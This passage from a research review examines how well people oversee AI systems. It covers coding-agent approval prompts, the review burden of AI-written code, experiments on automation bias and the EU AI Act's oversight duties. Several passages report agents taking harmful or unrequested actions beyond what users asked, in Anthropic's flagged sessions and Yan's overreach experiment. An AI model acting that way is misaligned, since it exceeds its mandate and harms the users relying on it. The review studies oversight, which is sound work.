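- Some interruptions have little to do with oversight. In 17% of them, the user thought the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.
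- The people who approve automatically may not be the people who interrupt. An average can rise on both counts even if many users do neither kind of checking.

The users with 750 sessions had also reached that number within about five months, so they were unusually heavy users and may have differed from the others from the start.

Other answers in Wu and colleagues' survey suggest that people don't replace approval with something better. Developers who gave agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often, and they didn't use more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited the agent's actions.

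Records from individual users could separate the two explanations by showing whether those who approve automatically also interrupt, and whether they do so before a risky action or only after the damage. Interruptions should cluster around consequential actions if people are monitoring, whereas complacent people should answer prompts faster and faster whatever the risk, and discover problems late. Researchers could also plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in sessions with and without prompts and count how many people stop them. Anthropic's experiment ran this test only on people who were answering prompts, so it shows that approval works badly but not that monitoring works better.

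There was a similar gap in real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the gap may exist because some keep manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic would have to assign the modes at random to rule out that explanation.

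### A company that doubled its output

Even if an agent does nothing dangerous while it works, someone still has to review its output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

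| | Before the goal was set | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer roughly doubled, but AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave smaller average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also consider their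 results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because few companies offer such favourable conditions.

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without commenting.

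The percentages understate the growth in code that no human reviewed, because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly ninefold, while the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65.

Reviewers examined AI-written code rather than simply approving it. After the goal was set, pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, adjusted for size, than others by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

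Studies of other projects give a mixed picture:

- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people, although they were merged faster.
- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.
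- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all pull requests, including those with no detected use of AI.

The last result suggests that when agents increase the amount of code, reviewers may also give less attention to their human colleagues' work. But the number of comments is only a rough measure of attention, since one good comment can take more attention than ten about formatting.

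### What flat revert rates show

Engineers can undo a merged change with a *revert*, a new pull request that restores the earlier code. In He and colleagues' study, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and a developer's share of reverts did not rise after the developer adopted AI. Reverts should have become more common if weaker review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, so this is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

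An unchanged revert rate is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same, because engineers revert only the faults they find. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 pull requests have a serious fault, engineers might find and revert 20 of them. Later, with less human review, 80 might have a serious fault, but engineers again find and revert only 20. The revert rate is 2% both times, but the number of hidden faults has doubled from 30 to 60.

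The number of reverts can also grow while their percentage stays steady. With AI use, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier number, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Engineers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose to 2.6 times, more than any other kind, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. Somewhat reassuringly, they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They call this result only suggestive because they had no data on which files each fix changed.

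Reverts also do not measure harm outside the code. In the online shop, a revert would remove the faulty discount rule but would not recover a leaked password. The revert rate would not show whether the code was becoming harder to maintain either, which might take years to matter.

The merge rate is no better as a measure of quality, because it measures what reviewers accepted, and the way they reviewed had changed. The rate fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, although He and colleagues describe the rate as essentially flat.

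### How much a person can review

The workload of approving actions depends on three numbers:

review time per hour = actions per hour × share sent to a person × time per review

Suppose a developer runs three agents at once and each proposes one action a minute, for a total of 180 an hour. The table compares three rules for which actions she must approve. The numbers are illustrative except for the last share, which is Anthropic's estimate of the proportion of actions that are irreversible.

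| Actions she must approve | Share | Reviews per hour | Time per review | Review time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 180 | 20 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Consequential ones | 5% | 9 | 2 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Irreversible ones only | 0.8% | 1.4 | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |

Approving everything would take all her time, even at 20 seconds per action. She would probably start approving without reading, or turn off the approval prompts. If she reviewed only the consequential actions, she could spend six times as long on each and still have 42 minutes of every hour for other work. Anthropic says Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. In a week that long, reviewing under the three rules would take her 20 hours, 6 hours and about 2.4 hours, respectively.

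Selective review saves time, but it catches more dangerous actions only if

(share of dangerous actions sent to her) × (share of those she catches) > share she would catch if she approved everything

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, which gives 36 dangerous actions in ten weeks. If she had to approve every action herself and did as well as Anthropic's testers overall, she would catch about 5. Suppose instead that a filter sends her 90% of the dangerous actions, or about 32, along with some harmless ones. If the extra time lets her catch 60% of those 32, she stops 19. But if she catches only 17%, as the testers did early in their sessions, she stops between 5 and 6, hardly more than without the filter. The benefit depends on whether people use the extra time to look more carefully.

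*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do. In this experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action separately. Another group first set rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

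The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but fewer prompts did not make people stricter. The group with rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in the group that approved each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133. Some may have been happy with an action they had not asked for, so these approvals may not all have been mistakes. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted setup time.

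Deciding which actions a person must see is also hard. The same upload is routine if it goes to a company's private code repository and a leak if it goes to a public one, so the filter must check the destination as well as the command. Letting reversible actions through without approval is safe only if someone notices a mistake while it can still be undone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

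None of this reduces the work of reviewing finished code. If each pull request takes 15 minutes to review, one developer's monthly output at He and colleagues' company would have taken a colleague about 5 hours to review before the goal was set and 11 hours in April 2026. Some companies give this work to their most experienced staff. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). A senior engineer reviewing the work of three colleagues, each with the April 2026 output, would spend about 33 hours a month on it. If she hurried and missed a serious fault, she might be blamed for a failure that the workload had made likely. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the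 force of a crash.

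## Which measures against misplaced trust have been tested

An organisation that wants its people to catch an AI system's errors can train them, or have the system explain its answers and show how confident it is. It can make people decide, or at least wait, before they see the answer. It can also plant test errors, tell people when they make mistakes, and pay them for accuracy. Researchers have tested most of these measures in experiments.

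A good measure makes people reject wrong advice more often without making them reject right advice much more often. Few studies report both rates, and even fewer report what the measure would cost.

### How far teams fall short

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

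The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone where the AI was better. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe found both a gain and a loss with the same interface, the same participant pool and equally accurate AI.

| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
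|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, urging people to be careful will do little if they don't know enough to tell good advice from bad.

Teams did worst when choosing between fixed options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they showed a small average gain that could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to rely on. Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

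### Explanations and displayed confidence

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to how well teams did. Explanations are meant to let people check the AI's reasoning, and confidence figures are meant to show them where to check. Both may still change what people do, even if team performance stays the same. If an explanation leads people to accept more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, the gains from good advice and the losses from bad advice can cancel out.

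Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people rarely study each explanation, because doing so takes effort. Instead, people form a general impression of the AI's competence, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. This fits the case of CORA, the dermatology system, whose citations seem to have made doctors more willing to accept its wrong answers.

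Explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to make the effort, according to a Stanford University analysis cited in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). For example, a doctor might be able to quickly check a link to the exact sentence in a guideline, but a page of statistical reasoning might take longer to check than the diagnosis takes to make.

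A confidence figure helps only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. The experimental Air Force targeting program that was usually wrong but reported high confidence would have misled anyone who relied on its figure. Better cues can help, as they did in the 2026 trial with AI-trained physicians. But the researchers planted the errors in that trial, so a hospital could expect a similar gain only if its cues flagged naturally occurring errors as well as the trial's cues flagged the planted ones.

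### Making people think before they see the answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, their term for designs meant to break the habit of accepting advice without thinking. In one design, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to answer first and could then change their answer. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the picture.

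The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with one that tasted similar but contained less. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. For comparison, participants also worked without AI, or with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of these designs also displayed the AI's confidence when it was low.

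| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function chose correctly more than three times as often as people with an immediate explanation, though still much less often than people without AI. But overall they did no better than people with an immediate explanation. The published averages, which are rounded, imply that they did slightly worse on the three quarters of questions where the AI was right, with roughly 67% correct compared with 72%.

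That loss matters a great deal when the AI is accurate. If the same changes, a gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 5 when it is right, occurred with a system that is wrong in only 1 of 20 cases, overall accuracy would fall by almost 4 points. Forced reflection therefore makes most sense in cases where the AI is weak or where its errors would do the most harm.

Participants also had to choose the best replacement ingredient. On the complete task, they copied the AI's wrong answer 26% of the time with a forcing function and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The three designs also did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives an organisation no reason to choose the most time-consuming one. A click takes almost no time, a 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to a day with 100 decisions, and deciding first means doing the work as if there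 were no AI.

Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off with acceptance, because people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. On average, though, people liked the designs about equally, rating them 3.6 out of 5 with a forcing function and 3.8 with an immediate explanation. The benefit was larger among people who enjoy demanding mental work, whose fully correct answers to the questions that the AI got wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others they rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

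Deciding first doesn't reliably protect experts either. The doctors who used CORA all answered alone before they saw its answer, and its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. They might have done even worse if they had seen its answer first, but the study did not test this.

### Pay, feedback and "cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any checking. It distinguishes this from delegating a narrow task, such as using a calculator for a sum, while staying in charge of the reasoning. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, reports their view that AI is now a third mode of thinking, as influential as intuition and deliberation. Their experiments support the narrower claim that people often adopt an AI's answer when it is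 wrong.

Participants solved puzzles that tempt people into an obvious but wrong answer, and most could consult an AI chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, 121 people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. The 238 people with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the answers it gave them were wrong.

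Another experiment gave half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they liked. When they consulted the chatbot, people with unlimited time followed 74.6% of its wrong answers, compared with 72.3% for those with 30 seconds, so the extra time did not lead people to check. A compulsory wait may work differently, because it comes before the answer appears and people have nothing to copy in the meantime.

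The most encouraging experiment involved 450 people online. Some received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others received neither the money nor the feedback.

| When people consulted the chatbot | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |

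People with the bonus and feedback became better at telling right advice from wrong, which caution alone cannot achieve. If these rates applied to the hypothetical AI that gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, the team's total would rise from about 842 to 897. Accepting more right advice would account for 44 of the 55 extra correct answers. The team would still do worse than the AI alone, although people would probably overrule such an accurate system less often than these rates assume.

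The experiment leaves some doubt about how well pay and feedback protect people from wrong advice. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so the effect of each is unknown. People with both still followed 58% of the wrong advice. They also improved on a puzzle they had to solve without AI, from 42.4% to 64.2% correct, so they were probably thinking harder in general. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was about 19 percentage points below this unaided level, while people without pay and feedback were about 12 points below theirs. Wrong advice therefore seems to have lowered accuracy at least as much with pay and feedback as without them.

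*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit that they did not know an answer, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for correct answers did not remove this effect either. This matters in high-stakes work because someone who admits to not knowing can ask a colleague or order another test.

Immediate feedback is also hard to provide outside a laboratory. A radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for two years, and a targeting officer may never learn who was in a building. Klingbeil and colleagues also found that seeing an AI's mistakes does not always change what people do. People in Shaw and Nave's experiment responded more, perhaps because they had money at stake and the chatbot was wrong half the time.

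### Training and knowledge of AI

Training should help by teaching people when a system is likely to fail, but most of the evidence is indirect. The Pakistani trial of faulty ChatGPT advice, for instance, had no untrained group for comparison. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which measures applied when doctors were making a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about their biases did.

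*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared people with different levels of prior knowledge about AI, using a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

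People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know. If they are right, staff who take a short introductory course on AI could rely on it more than staff who take none.

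The survey alone isn't enough to establish that conclusion. People who changed their answer were sometimes following correct advice, so a high rate of switching isn't necessarily bad. Very few people were at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. People who choose to learn about AI may also differ in other ways from people whose employer sends them on a course.

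### The West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where students learn about military technology and AI. It compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where a careful viewer could check the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and civilians in 18.2%. The paper's more prominent figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, seem to be shares of all AI advice, including correct advice.

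The cadets did better, but the study did not randomly assign people to West Point, so it was not a trial of training. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians, who did hardly better than guessing between two options and so had good reason to take advice. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, before chatbots became widespread. The cadets still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background. However, AI background did not itself predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI explains the cadets' better results.

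The paper also reports that cadets and civilians were about equally likely to reject correct advice (44.4% and 45.1%). These figures are hard to interpret. About half of the advice was correct, so if the figures are shares of all advice, people rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The figures probably include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

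The experiment also tested a simple confidence label. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it said that testing was still under way. Civilians hardly reacted to the label. The advice was equally likely to be right with either label, so heeding the label could not make anyone more accurate. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it would be useful only if the labels reflected real test results.

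### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

People can know a system's limits, watch it closely and still fail to step in. In the Volvo study *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers in three test-track experiments supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to brake or steer to avoid. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

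According to the researchers, the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks where the driver is looking would not have detected this. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of the participants and found three patterns of behaviour earlier in the drive that were linked to crashing. If these patterns also hold on ordinary roads, a car might be able to identify a driver who relies on it too much before anything goes wrong.

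The result doesn't prove that the instructions and reminders were useless, because more drivers might have crashed without them. A direct request to act seems to work much better. In related experiments, no driver crashed when a more automated car asked them to take over before the same event. But a system can make such a request only if it detects that it is about to fail.

### Help built for speed

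Misplaced trust may depend partly on the kind of help a system gives. Spatola reports that in his own research, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported their own thinking. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. His article gives no sample size or effect size, so an employer cannot use it to weigh the lost vigilance against the time saved.

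*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar loss outside the laboratory. People learning maths with generative AI spent less time on problems and learned less. The effect varied with how closely someone supervised them. Calculators and search engines had saved time without a comparable loss, which the paper attributes to students still doing the reasoning themselves. This study is about students' learning rather than professionals' vigilance, but both studies suggest that a system can look successful while its users become less able to correct it.

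An organisation that measures only speed during a pilot would miss this. Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated use of a system. Such a test requires wrong answers, and a good system rarely produces enough of them.

### Planted errors

Airport security has long dealt with this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, then telling the screener that the weapon was artificial. Screeners therefore see threats often enough to keep looking for them, and they find out immediately when they have missed an artificial one. The airport also gets a record of how many artificial weapons each screener catches.

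The practice may not transfer directly to AI advice. A screener looks for the weapon herself, whereas a person who checks an AI system has to doubt an answer that is usually right. Some evidence suggests that seeing errors helps. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently highly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Planted errors might keep people as alert as the less reliable system did, without the harm from real errors.

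Most researchers who planted errors in AI output did so to measure how people behave. The mammography experiment and Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed how often people miss such errors, but not whether regular tests with feedback would make them miss fewer. The bait tasks in the simulated surveillance team were meant as a safeguard, but no real people took part.

Such tests could take only modest effort. Suppose a radiologist reads 20,000 scans a year with software that is wrong on 20 of them. The hospital may never find out which 20, and they would be too few to judge her by anyway. If it added 100 scans with planted errors and she caught 30, it could estimate her catch rate to within about nine percentage points. Reading these scans at a minute each would take her less than two hours a year. Somebody would also have to prepare them and ensure that none affected a patient's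 treatment. The hospital would also need to track how often she rejected correct advice, because she could pass the tests by distrusting everything.

### Repairing and managing trust

After a failure, an organisation may want people to regain trust in a system it has fixed. Fike and colleagues describe research by de Visser, Pak and Shaw on *trust repair*, which found that people do not lose trust in the same way as they gain it. Apologies, explanations or more openness about how the system works may help to restore it. People may also blame a failure on temporary circumstances and keep relying on a system that is still faulty. An apology that restores trust before the fault is fixed would do harm, so a successful repair has to change how people act on right and wrong advice as well as how they feel.

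*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes managing trust continuously in teams such as firefighters searching a building with robots. Before a mission, the team would answer a short survey about its trust in the robots, learn where the robots are likely to fail, and agree on when a person takes control. During the mission, the system would estimate trust from signs such as a person's gaze or how closely people and robots coordinate their movements, then adjust the robots' behaviour.

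The aim is enough trust for the task rather than as much as possible. The robots can try to build trust when it is too low, and the system can dampen trust when the robots are becoming less capable. A person can also take more control, so that the task requires less trust. For example, a robot might search rooms alone but ask a person to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian escape.

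Taking over control looks the most dependable of these options because it doesn't require anyone to change their attitude. But it needs a person with the time and awareness to take over, and a busy team may not have one. Webb and Hunt offer a framework but no trial of its effect. A trial would have to show that the signs of trust the system measures predict whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

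### Effects and costs side by side

None of these experiments shows how long an effect lasts. The meal task took an average of 15 minutes, the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Volvo drivers met the obstacle after half an hour. A measure that works because it is new, such as a compulsory wait, could lose its effect within weeks, while feedback might work better the longer people receive it. An organisation would have to repeat its measurements over months to find out.

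The figures in the table come from different tasks, so they do not rank the measures.

| Measure | Setting | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Cost in time or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations or displayed confidence (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 106 experiments on many tasks | No separate figure; no significant effect on overall results | No separate figure | Not measured |
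| Reliability cues for each recommendation | 72 physicians, written cases | Overall score 7.6 points higher, all advice combined | Included in the overall score | Depends on developing cues that work on real errors |
| Clicking, deciding first or waiting (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199 people online, meals | Down from 64% to 48% for the choice of ingredient | No direct figure; accuracy about 5 points lower when the AI was right | 30 seconds per decision for the wait |
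| Bonus with immediate feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 450 people online, puzzles | Down from 80% to 58% | Down from 12% to 8% | 20 cents per correct answer, plus a lottery |
| Military education (Kahn and colleagues) | 236 cadets and 702 civilians, not randomised | 8% for cadets, 18% for civilians | No usable figure | Not measured |
| Instructions and reminders (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*) | 76 drivers on a test track | 28% failed to step in and crashed | Not measured | Not measured |
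| Support for thinking instead of direct answers (Spatola) | His own experiments | Better detection of later errors, size not given | Not given | Some loss of speed, size not given |
| Planted errors | Simulated surveillance team | Mission success about 20 points higher | Not measured | 20–30% running overhead for the whole defence |
| Active trust management (Webb and Hunt) | Proposal for human-robot teams | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

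## A law, a government toolkit and an engineering method for managing the human side of AI risk

An organisation using any of these measures also has to decide who is responsible for them and how to notice when they fail. The European Union's AI Act makes some of these decisions compulsory. The UK government has published a toolkit for working through them, and researchers have proposed an engineering method, a way of training operators and a map of how the risks affect each other.

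There is little evidence so far that any of these approaches works. The EU's oversight duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. British officials have used their toolkit on one of their own AI tools, but they don't report measuring what the toolkit changed. The researchers' ideas are still proposals, and the papers that present them include no trials.

### What the EU AI Act requires

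The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it in its work. The main oversight duties cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so a European army could use a system like Patriot or Maven without meeting these duties.

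Article 14 covers design. Under the 2024 text, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
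- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This guards against one person's lapse, but the same image may still mislead both people.

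Article 26 covers the use of high-risk AI systems. The 2024 text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The July 2026 version, in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still requires deployers to choose competent people for this role.

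The provider therefore supplies the stop button, and the deployer supplies someone able to press it. Either can fail without the other failing. For example, a clinic might buy a system with an excellent override function but reprimand nurses for using it.

### Later dates and a weaker duty on AI literacy

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the leasing industry's trade association, Leaseurope. The European Commission had wanted to link the delay to the readiness of supporting standards and guidance, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital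 Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

The Omnibus also changed Article 4, which applies to AI systems in general. The original text required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", as quoted in *AI literacy* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

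Organisations must still promote knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure a specific level of it, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. A&O Shearman calls this an "obligation of means", which requires effort rather than a result. An employer who runs a reasonable course has therefore probably met Article 4, even if staff learn little from it. Article 26 is more demanding because it requires overseers of high-risk systems to actually be competent.

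### Whether the duty produces a capable overseer

The law requires capable overseers, but an employer needs much longer to train one than to appoint one. The automation that the law regulates may also make capable overseers scarcer. At a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described a study in which fewer people had the experience to know when and how to intervene as an organisation automated more of its tasks. David Bates of Harvard University worried that people would oversee AI less closely as it became more accurate.

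The abilities listed in Article 14 also offer less protection than they seem to. Awareness of automation bias did not protect the Pakistani physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on judging AI output. A stop button helps only if someone realises in time that they must press it. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the workshop about people who could monitor autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash.

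Formal authority may not be enough either. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed reasons people keep safety concerns to themselves, including oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. These are individual speakers' views, and the proceedings give few figures. But the US Navy found the same kind of problem after the Gettysburg shootdown, a lack of "forceful backup".

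Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that such laws require an overseer to be present without ensuring that she can do the job. This is a little unfair to the AI Act, which mentions competence, training and authority. But Articles 14 and 26 don't specify how many errors an overseer must catch or how many decisions she can reasonably review in an hour. Htin also points out that hospitals may buy a system because it detects patterns that doctors cannot see. A doctor then cannot verify its output by looking at the same image.

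An overseer in that position may take the blame for a failure she could not have prevented, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Htin's example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

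The legal duty can still help. A nurse who has no time to check a system's output can point to Article 26 when she asks for support, and a regulator can use it to ask the hospital for proof that its overseers are competent.

### What evidence a regulator could ask for

A training certificate shows that someone attended a course. To find out whether she can oversee the system, a regulator could ask for:

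- results from tests with planted errors, showing how often staff reject wrong output and how often they accept right output;
- the number of decisions each overseer handles and the time she has for each, since an excessive workload can defeat even a skilled reviewer;
- records of overrides and whether they turned out to be right, along with a timed drill in stopping the system;
- a list of the information she can consult that does not come from the system;
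- repeated measurements of how well staff work without the system;
- reports of errors and near misses.

The override rate would not be enough by itself. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the overseer overrides 20 answers. Her override rate is 2% whether she caught every error or rejected 20 correct answers and missed all the errors.

A handful of tests would not be enough either. If staff catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 39% to 81% for their true catch rate. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. A small clinic might have to pool its results with those of other clinics that use the same system.

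The way a regulator uses the evidence can distort it. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University told the National Academies workshop that surgical students who trained with an AI system that recorded their mistakes were so afraid of making one that they performed unnaturally. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting accidents. A hospital with no reported errors may therefore be safe or may have staff who are afraid to report them. Planted errors could help distinguish these cases, because the hospital would know how many its staff should have reported.

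Courts could ask for evidence too. American judges often assess negligence with the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, the useful comparison is between its cost and the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a hospital could spend $20,000 a year on drills in which staff practise recognising AI failures. Without the drills, there is a 3% chance each year of a missed error that causes $3 million of harm. If drills cut the chance to 2%, they prevent an expected loss of $30,000, and a hospital that skipped them would be negligent under the formula. If they cut it only to 2.5%, they prevent $15,000, and it would not be. The answer depends on how well the drills work, which few organisations have measured.

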